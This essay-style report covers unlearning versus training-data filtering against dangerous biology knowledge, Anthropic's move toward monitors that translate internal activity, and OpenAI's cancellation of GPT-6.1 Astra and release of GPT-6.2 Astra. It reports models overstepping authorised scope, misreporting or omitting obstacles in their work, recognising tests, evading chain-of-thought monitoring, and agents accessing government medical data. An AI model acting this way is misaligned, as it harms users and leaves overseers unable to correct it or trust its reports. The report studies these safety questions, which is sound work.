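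Unlearning is one way to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Developers adjust a finished model's weights until it does badly on a dangerous subject but still does well on others. This takes fairly little compute and works on models that already exist, but it often hides the knowledge without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining had not included the tested facts, most of the information must still have been in the weights.

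The other way is to filter the training data, so that the model is never trained on the dangerous material. The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion adjustable weights. Their filter had two stages, much like Anthropic's filter for chatbots. A search for suspicious terms picked out documents that might be dangerous, and a classifier then examined those more closely. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

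The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on texts related to biological threats. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). An attacker would have to collect a lot of specialised text and know which parts to use, and someone able to do that probably needs the model less.

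| | Unlearning | Filtering the training data |
|---|---|---|
| When developers can use it | After training, including on existing models | Only before training a new model |
| Resistance to retraining | Usually weak | Strong in the models tested so far |
| Cost | Low | Low for a planned model, very high if it means retraining an existing one |
| Dangerous information in the prompt | Some related methods help | The model can still use it |

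Filtering does not prevent the failure in the last row. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. A model that was never trained on text about a pathogen can still answer questions about it when given a paper on the subject. This matters more now than it did a few years ago, because many models can search the web, and an agent might find the paper by itself.

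O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, circuit-breaking, partly closes this gap. It trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce dangerous content, wherever the information came from. The two methods complement each other, at least against someone who only writes prompts. Someone who can retrain the model can attack the circuit-breaking first and then supply the information, so an openly released model would still be vulnerable to its most capable users.

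Filtering also depends on finding nearly all the dangerous documents. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more as models grow. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by steering knowledge of a chosen subject into a dedicated set of weights during training, then deleting those weights. In small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject, this method handled mislabelled documents better than filtering did. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

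*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about scale. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, instead of whole documents, out of the training data. The method became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medicine as ordinary models trained with 1/7,000 as much computation. Medicine was a convenient stand-in for dangerous subjects because researchers can openly measure models' knowledge of it.

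Unlearning may also be repairable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a partly scrambled copy of an unlearned model to imitate that model. The copy learned the model's behaviour but little of the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden. At the method's strongest setting, the copy resisted relearning the removed knowledge as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing needed for full retraining. That comparison used language and arithmetic tasks, but the method also made unlearning harder to reverse on a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It could suit a developer who has already trained a model and would rather not start again.

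For biology, filtering looks like the better replacement for a new open model. Few users need detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and those who do can often get it elsewhere. Filtering looks much less promising for cybersecurity, because the skills for finding a flaw in a program overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing programs. A model trained without them would be of little use to programmers. Even in biology, the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues may not apply to models far more capable than the ones they trained, since such models might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

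### A change of aim in interpretability

Developers sometimes have to find a substitute for a safety measure that they hoped for but that has not become available. For years, many researchers hoped that interpretability would eventually let them understand a neural network completely. Developers could then have checked directly whether a model had a hidden goal, instead of inferring it from tests that the model might recognise.

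On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from seeking a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team will concentrate on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text is turning out to be feasible, and Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools for doing this.

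The decision makes sense if the next 18 months are especially risky. It also comes as models' written reasoning is becoming less informative, and a monitor that reads internal activity might notice a plan that the model leaves out of its chain of thought. But such a monitor gives weaker assurance than the original goal promised. A complete explanation of a model could in principle show that it has no hidden aim, whereas a translation of its internal activity may miss one. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

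Anthropic will also have to use the translations carefully. If it trained its models to produce reassuring ones, its monitor might stop detecting anything, as OpenAI's did when that company penalised bad reasoning.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). One measured whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

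These faults are worse together. If an agent oversteps its authority but admits it, the user can undo the damage and set stricter limits. If it also misreports what it did, the user may never find out. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that effective oversight becomes much harder without an accurate account of what a system has done. Misreporting therefore weakens human supervision, which is one of the measures that should catch an agent overstepping its authority.

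Withdrawal was also less disruptive at this point because nobody was relying on GPT-6.1 Astra yet, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days after they had started using it. The cancellation was still awkward for OpenAI because it came the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

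OpenAI's customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which made it easier to cancel the new model. The cancellation prevented things from getting worse on the two measures, but its benefit was limited because GPT-6 Astra had serious faults of its own. The UK AI Security Institute published its findings about GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on the same day.

It is hard to say how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra would have been. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported the decision and compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli said the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean a failure rate that rose from 1% to 2%, or from 1% to 20%.

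### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI withdrew one product but said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while trying to correct the faults. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared "does not necessarily address the underlying issue", and asked for evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests.

Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz goes through the results, which OpenAI compares mainly with those of GPT-6 Astra.

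| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially of work as an agent | Similar |
| Reporting on its own work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Test awareness | More signs of it |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Better at evading it in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses |

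OpenAI seems to have brought the new model back to the level of GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most measures. It also applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet and increased its monitoring. That is a reasonable basis for a release if GPT-6 Astra was acceptable. Mowshowitz doubts that it was, and adds that the new model may be worse despite equal scores, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

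The result for reporting is the most awkward, because inaccurate reporting was one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may well be much better than the cancelled one and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. Leaving out an obstacle may also be less serious than what the cancelled model did. But outsiders can't tell whether the repair succeeded or OpenAI lowered its standard unless OpenAI publishes that standard and all three models' scores against it.

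### Who should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision, but that the decision should not have been left to OpenAI. A company that loses money by cancelling a model is a poor judge of whether to cancel it, and even if OpenAI behaves responsibly, a rival may see the delay as a chance to get ahead. Jackson also doubts OpenAI in particular, because it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

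Several experts quoted by the Science Media Centre agreed that outside control was needed. Barez called for independent oversight and warned against companies capturing regulation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to lead in setting clear, enforceable rules, and thought that slowing AI development was beside the point.

The comparison with cars supports this, because California's regulator could suspend Cruise's permits without the company's agreement. But outside control doesn't guarantee a good decision. The US order against Fable 5 responded to a bypass that added little danger, judging by the published evidence. OpenAI at least had test results for the model it was judging. A government would need the same results, staff who can interpret them, and criteria it set before the dispute began.

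A compromise would let the developer decide first and give an outside body the power to overrule a release. The UK AI Security Institute already does much of the testing this would require. It found serious problems in GPT-6 Astra but published them more than three weeks after the model went on sale. The same tests would have been more useful before the release, even if they had delayed it by those three weeks.

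Release controls would also not cover models that companies use only internally. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no release decision by the company or a government would have applied to it. OpenAI withdrew that model only after the break-in.
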